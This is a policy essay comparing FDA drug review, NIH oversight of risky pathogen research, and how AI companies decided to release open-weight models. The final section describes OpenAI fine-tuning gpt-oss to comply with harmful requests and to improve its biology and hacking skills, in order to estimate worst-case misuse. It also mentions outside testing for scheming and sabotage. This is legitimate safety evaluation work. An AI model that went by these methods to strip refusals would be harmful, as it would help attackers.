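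A simplified example shows why the answer depends on the disease. Suppose 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs go through trials, each large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing at the usual significance threshold. Suppose also that for a deadly disease, rejecting an effective drug does 5 units of harm and approving an ineffective one does 1, and that for a mild disease these numbers are reversed.

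| | Limit of 2.5% | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective drugs approved | 2.5 | 20 |
| Effective drugs refused | 20 | 2.5 |
| Total harm if the disease is deadly | 102.5 | 32.5 |
| Total harm if the disease is mild | 32.5 | 102.5 |

Under these assumptions, the usual 2.5% limit is best only if a false approval is about five times as harmful as a false refusal. That ratio may be reasonable for a new hay fever pill when good ones exist, but hardly for a drug to treat a cancer that kills most patients within a year.

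Isakov and colleagues' results follow this pattern. For pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual one. By using the same limit for both, the FDA was too strict with pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient with prostate cancer drugs.

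The calculation assumes that the limits do not affect which drugs companies test. Bates and colleagues object that looser limits attract worse drugs, and their objection is especially strong for pancreatic cancer. If a worthless drug had a 25% chance of passing, a company could expect to make money by testing it whenever the profit from approval was more than four times the cost of the trial. Someone also has to decide how many cases of nausea are as bad as one death. Isakov and colleagues see an advantage in this, because patients and doctors can dispute an agency's weights if it writes them down.

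The FDA has moved some way in this direction with the flexible thresholds in its June 2026 draft guidance. By March it had also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what people knew beforehand. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) discusses these methods.

### Fees and deadlines

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for urgent drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

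The economist Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost, counting the harm from every drug submitted under the new system that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, the gain from speed was at least two and a half times the loss. But they calculated the gain by estimating the monetary value of getting drugs sooner, largely from sales, and converting it into years of life. They did not count patients who lived longer, so their result shares some of the weakness of Peltzman's.

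In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker, and the physician Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials objected that most new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline anyway.

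Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, accused the FDA of missing others, and published his data. In the corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would noticeably change the result. Drugs that take reviewers until the deadline to approve may also be riskier to begin with.

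Both findings can be right, because hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for every drug, while a fixed deadline may push reviewers to settle a few difficult cases too early. These deadlines are much milder than the 60-day one Kelsey faced in 1960, since a drug now stays off the market if the FDA misses one. An agency could keep most of the gain in speed by letting reviewers extend the deadline when they have an unresolved safety question.

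*Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy. Even so, the FDA waited for trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before approving them.

### Industry influence and the aducanumab approval

In 2008 company fees paid for about half of the FDA's $680 million budget for reviewing new drugs, and the share has since grown to about two-thirds. A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so the fee does not buy approval. But Congress must reauthorise the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry beforehand. This process creates a risk because it gives the agency a reason to care how satisfied companies are with its speed.

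Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. One possible route to capture is the prospect of a job in that industry. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 26 cancer and blood-disease reviewers who had left the FDA and found that 15 went on to work for or advise drug companies. That does not show that anyone went easy on a future employer. People trained to evaluate cancer drugs have few other places to work, and a company may prefer to hire a reviewer known for being thorough.

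Aducanumab is better evidence of a problem, because the people who disagreed with the FDA did so publicly. Biogen, its developer, stopped two large trials in Alzheimer's patients in March 2019 after an early analysis suggested both would fail. With more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, while the other still showed no benefit. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though most of them had no serious symptoms.

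FDA officials then worked closely with Biogen on how to present the results, and they wrote a joint briefing for the advisory committee. One of the FDA's statisticians disagreed with the briefing's favourable assessment. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

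The FDA approved the drug the following June on a different basis. It granted accelerated approval, which is available to drugs for serious diseases if their effect on a biological marker is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not had a chance to vote on whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and three members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the agency's unusually close contact with Biogen and its failure to keep proper records of their meetings.

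Isakov and colleagues' method might recommend a looser standard for patients with a fatal disease and few treatments. The FDA's theory also had some support, since another amyloid drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial published in 2022. But the FDA changed its grounds for approval after outside experts had rejected the evidence, which is different from openly setting a lower standard of proof in advance.

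The damage was limited because Biogen had to convince others besides the FDA. It first charged $56,000 a year for the drug, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for it only in clinical trials. Few patients took the drug, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it.

### Political control

An agency can be independent of the companies it regulates without being independent of the government. The FDA is part of the federal health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. For decades, custom protected its scientists more than the law did. In autumn 2020, when President Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the election, the agency still insisted on about two months of safety data after vaccination.

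That custom weakened in 2025. In March the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA but said reviewers would keep their jobs. Peter Marks, who ran the vaccine centre, resigned under pressure the same month and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of spreading misinformation about vaccines. Prasad replaced him in May, left at the end of July after attacks from conservative activists, and returned within two weeks. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's long-serving head of cancer-drug review, took over the drug centre in November and announced his retirement about three weeks later. Makary resigned as commissioner in May 2026.

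These departures make the FDA's standards harder to predict, though they do not prove that it misjudged any particular drug. Henry and Ottaviani found benefits in announcing a standard and keeping to it, but those benefits are hard to get if the officials who announced the standard leave before the trial ends.

Congress has often tried to shield regulators from this kind of pressure by putting them in commissions whose members the president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, but overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The case arose when Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress cannot protect agency heads from removal if their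 agencies exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains.

The ruling strikes down only the removal protection for Federal Trade Commission members, but its reasoning threatens similar rules at many other commissions, according to FindLaw. The court had already let Trump remove members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission while their cases continued (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Roberts mentioned the courts and the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as bodies that do not necessarily exercise executive power (Michigan Public, 2026, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*). In a separate decision the same day, the court ruled that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not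 Fed director*).

*Slaughter* changes little for the FDA, whose commissioner the president could already fire at will. It matters more for a new regulator. Deciding whether a company may release a product is much more like the Federal Trade Commission's work than a central bank's, so the president could probably fire the head of an American AI licensing agency at will too. Supporters of presidential control argue that officials with this much power should answer to someone voters can remove. Political pressure has also sometimes improved the FDA. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists pushed it to create faster routes for drugs against fatal diseases.

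### Which failures a better design could prevent

Some of these problems would remain no matter how Congress funded the agency or chose its head. A reviewer needs time to learn what the developer already knows. One overcautious official can delay a whole class of products, as the heart-drug reviewer did, because companies have nowhere else to apply. The agency also makes one decision for everyone, including patients who would accept a greater risk. Better staff and a right of appeal can reduce these problems but not eliminate them.

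The British comparison suggests that much of the largest cost Peltzman identified came from how much evidence Congress required, rather than from outside review itself. Britain also had outside reviewers from 1963, but its research productivity fell much less than America's until it began to demand proof of effectiveness. Anyone deciding whether to release a product has to choose how much evidence to require, and a developer that held itself to Congress's standard would have to run the same trials.

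The 1992 user-fee arrangement led to rushed decisions near deadlines and dependence on fees that the industry helps negotiate. Congress could address both problems by funding reviews from taxes and allowing extensions. The aducanumab approval had a different cause. The officials who helped Biogen prepare its case also judged it, and the FDA could give those jobs to different people. Protecting the agency's head from dismissal is now the hardest of these changes to make in the United States, because it would take a new Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment. Congress can still require an agency to publish its evidence and its staff's objections, so outsiders can see when a decision departs from them.

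## Biosafety review by the agency that pays for the research

In American pathogen research, the agency that decides whether a risky experiment goes ahead is usually the one that would pay for it, whereas the FDA judges drugs that other people pay to develop. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of this work and runs laboratories that do some of it. It has also written and enforced many of the safety rules.

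### How the funder became the reviewer

NIH acquired its policing role largely by default. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some worried about what they might create. They turned to NIH, which issued safety guidelines in 1976. NIH had no legal authority over laboratories in general, so it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Congress debated bills that would have covered every laboratory but passed none.

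The White House took the same approach to research on dangerous pathogens. In 2017, its Office of Science and Technology Policy issued *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms*, which asked each agency that conducted or funded such research to develop its own review. This needed no new law, because an agency can attach conditions to its funding. But it left the reviewing to agencies that wanted the research done.

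NIH and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), openly supported research on dangerous pathogens. In December 2017 NIH lifted a three-year pause on funding for some gain-of-function experiments. Its director, Francis Collins, called such research important for countering fast-changing pathogens, according to Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause gain function research*. HHS begins the web page introducing its review process, ASPR's *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, by calling research on potential pandemic pathogens "essential to protecting global health and security". Collins and HHS may well have been right, but an agency that has publicly vouched for a line of research has something to lose if it then finds a project too dangerous to fund.

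### The 2017 framework

HHS adopted its own framework in December 2017. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", microbes that are likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people and that scientists have made more transmissible or more harmful. A proposal went through four steps.

1. A scientist applied to NIH for a grant, and other scientists scored the proposal on its merits, as they do for any grant.
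2. Staff at the NIH institute that might fund the work decided whether it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use such a pathogen. If they thought so, they sent it to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks.
3. A committee of HHS officials from several fields considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. It then recommended funding the project, changing it or turning it down.
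4. The institute made the final decision. The committee's advice did not bind it.

The committee was outside NIH but in the same department, so it was independent of the staff who picked the project but not of the department that paid for it.

ASPR's official record, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, describes what happened to the first two projects. Both had NIH grants when the funding pause began in October 2014, and NIH redirected the money to other experiments within the same grants. In 2018 NIH referred both projects to the committee, which found no equally effective method that carried less risk. The committee recommended funding them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, which became terms of the grants. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that handles most of this research, released the money in 2019.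 The scientists had waited more than four years, mostly because of the pause rather than the review.

### Committees at the scientist's own institution

Universities and other laboratories do some of the checking themselves. NIH requires any institution it supports to have an institutional biosafety committee if it works with engineered genetic material. The committee must have at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution, and it checks matters such as containment and training. The institution must report serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to NIH's comparison of current and proposed rules (2026).

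Since 2015 many institutions have also needed a second body, called an institutional review entity, to examine research that someone could misuse. Under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, this body must have at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The body and the scientist applying for the grant write the assessment of risks and benefits together.

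Local committees know things that officials in Washington do not, such as whether a laboratory's staff follow its procedures. They are less well placed to judge whether anyone should do an experiment at all. The scientist is often a colleague of the committee members, and the institution receives overhead payments with each federal grant. An escaped virus would also harm people far from the university, whom the committee does not represent.

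NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending the work of biosafety committees from engineered genetic material to biohazards in general, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Comments closed on 19 October, and the proposal was still a draft in late November.

### Three reviews in five years

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 2017 framework in January 2023. By then the HHS committee had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH (The Hill, *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*).

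The main weakness that GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) identified was in the second step. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated", so staff could interpret it differently from one proposal to the next. HHS therefore could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should.

Three reviews in five years could mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that NIH staff referred too little of it. Nobody outside NIH could tell which, because the committee saw only what NIH sent. The people who decided whether a project needed a second opinion worked for the agency that wanted to fund it, and even a committee that never made a mistake would have had no say over projects they didn't refer.

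GAO recommended that HHS define the phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, GAO also asked HHS to tell researchers, Congress and the public who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had.

### The EcoHealth grants

A week after GAO's report, the HHS inspector general published *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit of a set of NIH grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had awarded EcoHealth nearly $8 million, and EcoHealth had passed about $600,000 of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The audit examined how NIH and EcoHealth supervised the work and did not address where COVID-19 came from.

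NIH saw possible risks in the research but never referred it to the HHS committee, because NIH staff decided that the research did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and was not likely to create one. Instead, NIH added a condition that EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and report the result immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

This was a sensible precaution, but it depended on someone reading the results. EcoHealth's progress report was due in September 2019. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023) reported that NIH did not follow up until nearly two years later. EcoHealth blamed NIH's online system, which it said had locked it out. The Wuhan institute did not answer EcoHealth's requests for data.

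NIH also ended the grant too abruptly in 2020, soon after President Trump said the virus could have come from the Wuhan laboratory. The auditors found that NIH had given no valid reason for ending it and had not given EcoHealth the required information about how to appeal, according to SUFE's *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped*, a reposted news brief.

The auditors questioned only $89,171 of EcoHealth's spending, about 1% of the total. NIH tracked that spending much better than it tracked the virus research done by EcoHealth's partner.

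The audit is better evidence about what happens after approval than about the initial review. A funder that approves a project on conditions has to keep checking that they are met, and NIH did not. In January 2025, more than five years after the progress report was due, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. None of this proves that the HHS committee would have rejected the project or that NIH put it in the wrong category.

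### What a funder can do that an outsider cannot

One argument for letting the funder do the review is that it has the expertise. NIH employs many of the people who understand this research, and its staff already read proposals in detail. A separate board would have to recruit from the same small field, where most scientists have NIH grants or hope to get them.

The funder also has influence early, because it sees the plan before the experiment begins, when the plan is still easy to change. In the two projects from 2018, the committee's changes became binding terms of the grants. The FDA advises companies on the design of their trials but cannot make them follow most of that advice. A reviewer who sees only a finished product has even fewer options, because the dangerous step may already be over.

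The strongest argument for review by the funding agency is that it can stop research by withholding money. In 2014 the government stopped a whole class of experiments by announcing that it would no longer pay for them, whereas before 1938 the FDA had to go to court to get a medicine off the market. Most academic laboratories could not survive long without federal grants, so the threat of losing them is serious.

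But the threat works only if the funder is willing to use it, and the EcoHealth audit suggests that NIH was reluctant until the project became a political embarrassment. The threat is also easy to misuse, because the agency can stop research for poor reasons without going to court, and the scientist may have little chance to object.

### Private money

A funder can impose rules only on people who take its money. A company or a wealthy donor could have paid for an experiment that NIH had refused to support, and the 2017 framework would not have applied to it.

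A 2022 experiment at Boston University showed part of this gap. Scientists there combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. NIH officials learned of the experiment from the news and asked why nobody had told them. The university replied that it had no duty to tell them because it had paid for the work itself. However, its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the experiment. The commission's authority comes from local laboratory rules rather than from grants, so it applies no matter who pays.

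Some federal law also applies to everyone. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to keep certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, and a few kinds of experiment need advance permission. The program mainly controls who may hold a pathogen and how securely. For most experiments, it does not assess whether the expected knowledge is worth the risk.

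The July 2026 policy covers more privately funded research, but not all of it. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must now screen all its research, whoever pays for it, and report the risky projects to its main federal funder every year. The U.S. Government only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to do the same, and warns that refusing may count against them if they later apply for it. A company that never intends to apply can ignore the warning. According to the policy, stopping this research everywhere would take a new law.

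### Secret reviewers and unpublished reasons

HHS did not announce its first two decisions under the 2017 framework, and the public learned of them from the press in early 2019. The department later published a short summary of each decision, but it did not release the committee members' names or their full reasoning.

The agency has good reasons to black out parts of a review. Grant proposals contain unpublished ideas that competitors could copy, a detailed discussion of risks could help someone planning an attack, and reviewers of controversial research may face threats. These are much weaker reasons for hiding what kind of experts took part or why they thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

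In another report, GAO found that HHS still did not routinely share important details about risks and safeguards with the public (CIDRAP, *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*). GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed but said it would work on it.

Secrecy does more damage when the funder is also the reviewer. People may trust the conclusion of a committee with no stake in the outcome without seeing its reasons. NIH and HHS had a stake, so publishing their reasons was one of the few ways they could have shown that it had not swayed them.

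### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that merged the 2017 framework with older rules from 2012 and 2014. Scientists and their institutions would screen proposals first, so referral would no longer depend on NIH staff alone. The riskiest projects would still go to a committee in the funder's department, and the funder would still decide whether to fund them.

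The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. On 7 May, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency was withdrawing its instructions for carrying out the policy and would stop accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all the others until a new policy was in place (University of Maine's *Research Compliance* reproduces the terms).

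The replacement came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans funding for the most dangerous work, so the government no longer weighs the benefits and risks of that work case by case. For projects that only might be dangerous, a single review body for all federal agencies should give its recommendation within 90 days.

The new rules address several faults of the old ones. Every applicant for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Auditing a quarter at random would miss about three-quarters of the wrong ones, but the HHS committee had no comparable way of finding projects that NIH had failed to refer. The body must also name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations.

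Grant agreements will state that compliance with the policy is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which people who cheat the government can owe three times its losses and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for a share of the money. A laboratory technician could therefore have a financial reason to report a project that the university had wrongly declared harmless.

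The new "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can be members, and the agency that would pay for the research still makes the final decision. But an agency that overrules the body will at least be rejecting a recommendation from outside its own staff.

Some scientists who agree that the old system was too weak also criticize the new one. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter control, said that in practice the policy could be either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), included both comments and reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis,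 would stay suspended for now.

Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, included no NIH guidance and still described the suspended projects as paused. If some of these projects turn out to be harmless, the suspension will have wrongly blocked them for well over a year. These projects can be counted, unlike the missing drugs that Peltzman tried to estimate.

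### A board with the power to refuse

The Risky Research Review Act would take the final decision away from the funder. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the current version in March 2025. The bill would create a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board with a budget of $30 million a year. According to LegisTrack's *Risky Research Review Act*, no federal agency could pay for high-risk life-science research without the board's approval.

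| | 2017 framework | July 2026 policy | Risky Research Review Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flags a risky project | The NIH institute that might fund it | The scientist and institution, with checks by the funding agency and review body | Applicants and agencies, which must make formal certifications |
| Who weighs benefit against risk | A committee of HHS officials | One body of officials and experts for all agencies | The board |
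| Who decides | The NIH institute | The funding agency | The board |
| What outsiders can check | Short summaries of some reviews | Members' names and a yearly report | Yearly reports and GAO audits |
| Research at institutions with no federal money | Not covered | Covered only if the institution volunteers | Not covered |

The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* argues for such a board on the grounds that its members should be free of agency bias and private financial interests. A separate board would have no research programme to defend. But it could become too cautious for the same reason as the FDA, since it would get more blame for an accident than credit for a vaccine. Its refusals would bind every federal agency, so a scientist whose project it refused could not get the money from another one.

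The board would be independent of NIH but, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, probably not of the president. It would control only federal funding, so it would place no new limits on privately funded laboratories.

The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. A Senate committee approved an earlier version 8 to 1 in September 2024 and the current one 11 to 2 in July 2025, with two Democrats opposed, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar in September 2025. By June 2026 the full Senate had not voted on it, and the House version had not moved since its introduction, as Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* shows. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

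## How AI developers decide to release open weights

An American company can publish an AI model's weights without convincing anyone outside the company, whereas a biologist who wants federal money for a risky experiment has to convince at least the agency funding it. Two developers, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, have described such a release decision in enough detail for outsiders to follow it from the first tests to the release.

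### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch of an open-weight language model about a week before it was due. He wanted more safety tests, especially in "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. Aidan Clark, a head of research at the company, explained that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire the model later (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). On 5 August, the company released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history".

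OpenAI judged its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on severe risks. Under this policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. In ordinary tests, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, fell below High in all three areas the framework covers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

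Those tests used the model with its refusals intact, so OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning to measure what a misuser could obtain from a model. Before release, they retrained the model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. The model kept its general abilities. The team assumed a skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

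For biology, they also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist datasets. Early experiments had shown that models were furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, using figures from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

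| Test | Human score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on obscure, hands-on knowledge | 63% (an expert better than 80% of the others) | Above |
| Questions on virus experiments that went wrong | 40% (average) | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median expert) | Below |
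| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (an expert better than 80% of the others) | Below |

The model beat the human scores on three tests but fell below them on both tests of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored lower on almost every biology test than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. However, the margin was not very large. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

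For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The training barely helped. The fine-tuned model still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not.

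These results more likely understate the danger than overstate it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Fine-tuning methods also keep improving while the weights stay available, so a test from 2025 cannot show what someone will be able to do with gpt-oss in 2028.

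### The comparison with other open models

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, ran its own tests and found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model.

While OpenAI was still testing, two other Chinese companies published stronger models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model now came close to gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

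If anything, the comparison was unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not fine-tune its competitors' models, whose worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. But the result also depended on when OpenAI made the comparison, since the same model would have looked like a bigger advance a month earlier.

### What outside experts recommended

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to critique its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

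Some of these changes made the tests stricter or more reliable. OpenAI added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures, wrote a new test using procedures that were not online, and reported how much of the model's poor performance came from refusing to answer. It also corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were.

OpenAI's model card gives reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in all the tests. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little from doing more. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA to set the threshold, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided information about safety that no other test did. The third was to compare open and closed models in a different way. OpenAI thought this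 would reveal little because its closed models rarely refused the test questions.

The most important disagreement was over the definition of High. METR (2025) asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it judges this through "a holistic process" that also considers safeguards and likely attackers. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had fixed thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not reveal them or explain how it had chosen them.

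OpenAI published its evidence in unusual detail but not the standard it used to judge that evidence. The omission matters because the results in the table are mixed. METR pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If a model had to beat the experts on all four to be rated High, that one test kept o3 below the threshold. If OpenAI used a different rule, outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came.

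METR classed five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the other, about criteria, as partly addressed. It did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, which was outside the narrow task the company had set. The outside experts helped with the checking, and OpenAI made the decision alone.

### Thinking Machines' release of Inkling

In 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of two models, Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small. It described the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Neither model was among the most capable, so the company mainly asked whether the release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the models would make dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because they handle images and sound or are easy to customise.

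The company itself tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. It also tested how they handled a broad range of harmful requests, and whether they could distinguish harmful prompts from similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

Four outside organisations received early access:

- Scale AI tried to make the models break the company's rules.
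- Handshake AI tested how they treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise a test.

None of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what open models already made possible. Where safeguards were the issue, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

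Thinking Machines trained "helpful-only" variants of its model to comply with harmful requests. The variants gave no new help with weapons or hacking and performed about as well as other open models. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This was a sensible set of tests, and the outside testers worked with the models directly, while METR only reviewed OpenAI's methods and results. But the fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines describes it, was less demanding than OpenAI's. A helpful-only variant shows what a model will do once it stops refusing. OpenAI also tried to make its model better at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker would. That difference may not have changed the result for Inkling, since OpenAI found that most of its model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. It would matter more for a stronger model.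 Thinking Machines also reports its conclusions without the scores, so readers cannot tell how close the "comparable" results were to "materially worse".

Thinking Machines calls its approach a framework and "not a complete release standard". The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, or what should make it stop.

### Meta and Muse Spark Open

Meta kept its first Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new policy the company published at the same time, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of human control over AI. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for use within Meta AI, its own assistant.

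Meta (2026) reported in July that the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached its "high risk" threshold before the company added protective measures. Meta released the model because it believed several layers of protection had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

In August, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented open models as a way to compete with DeepSeek and Moonshot. Meta released the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the two are the same model. The model can run on two desktop computers.

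According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model met the release thresholds in the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which the July report called by an older name. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be open. It referred readers to a model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

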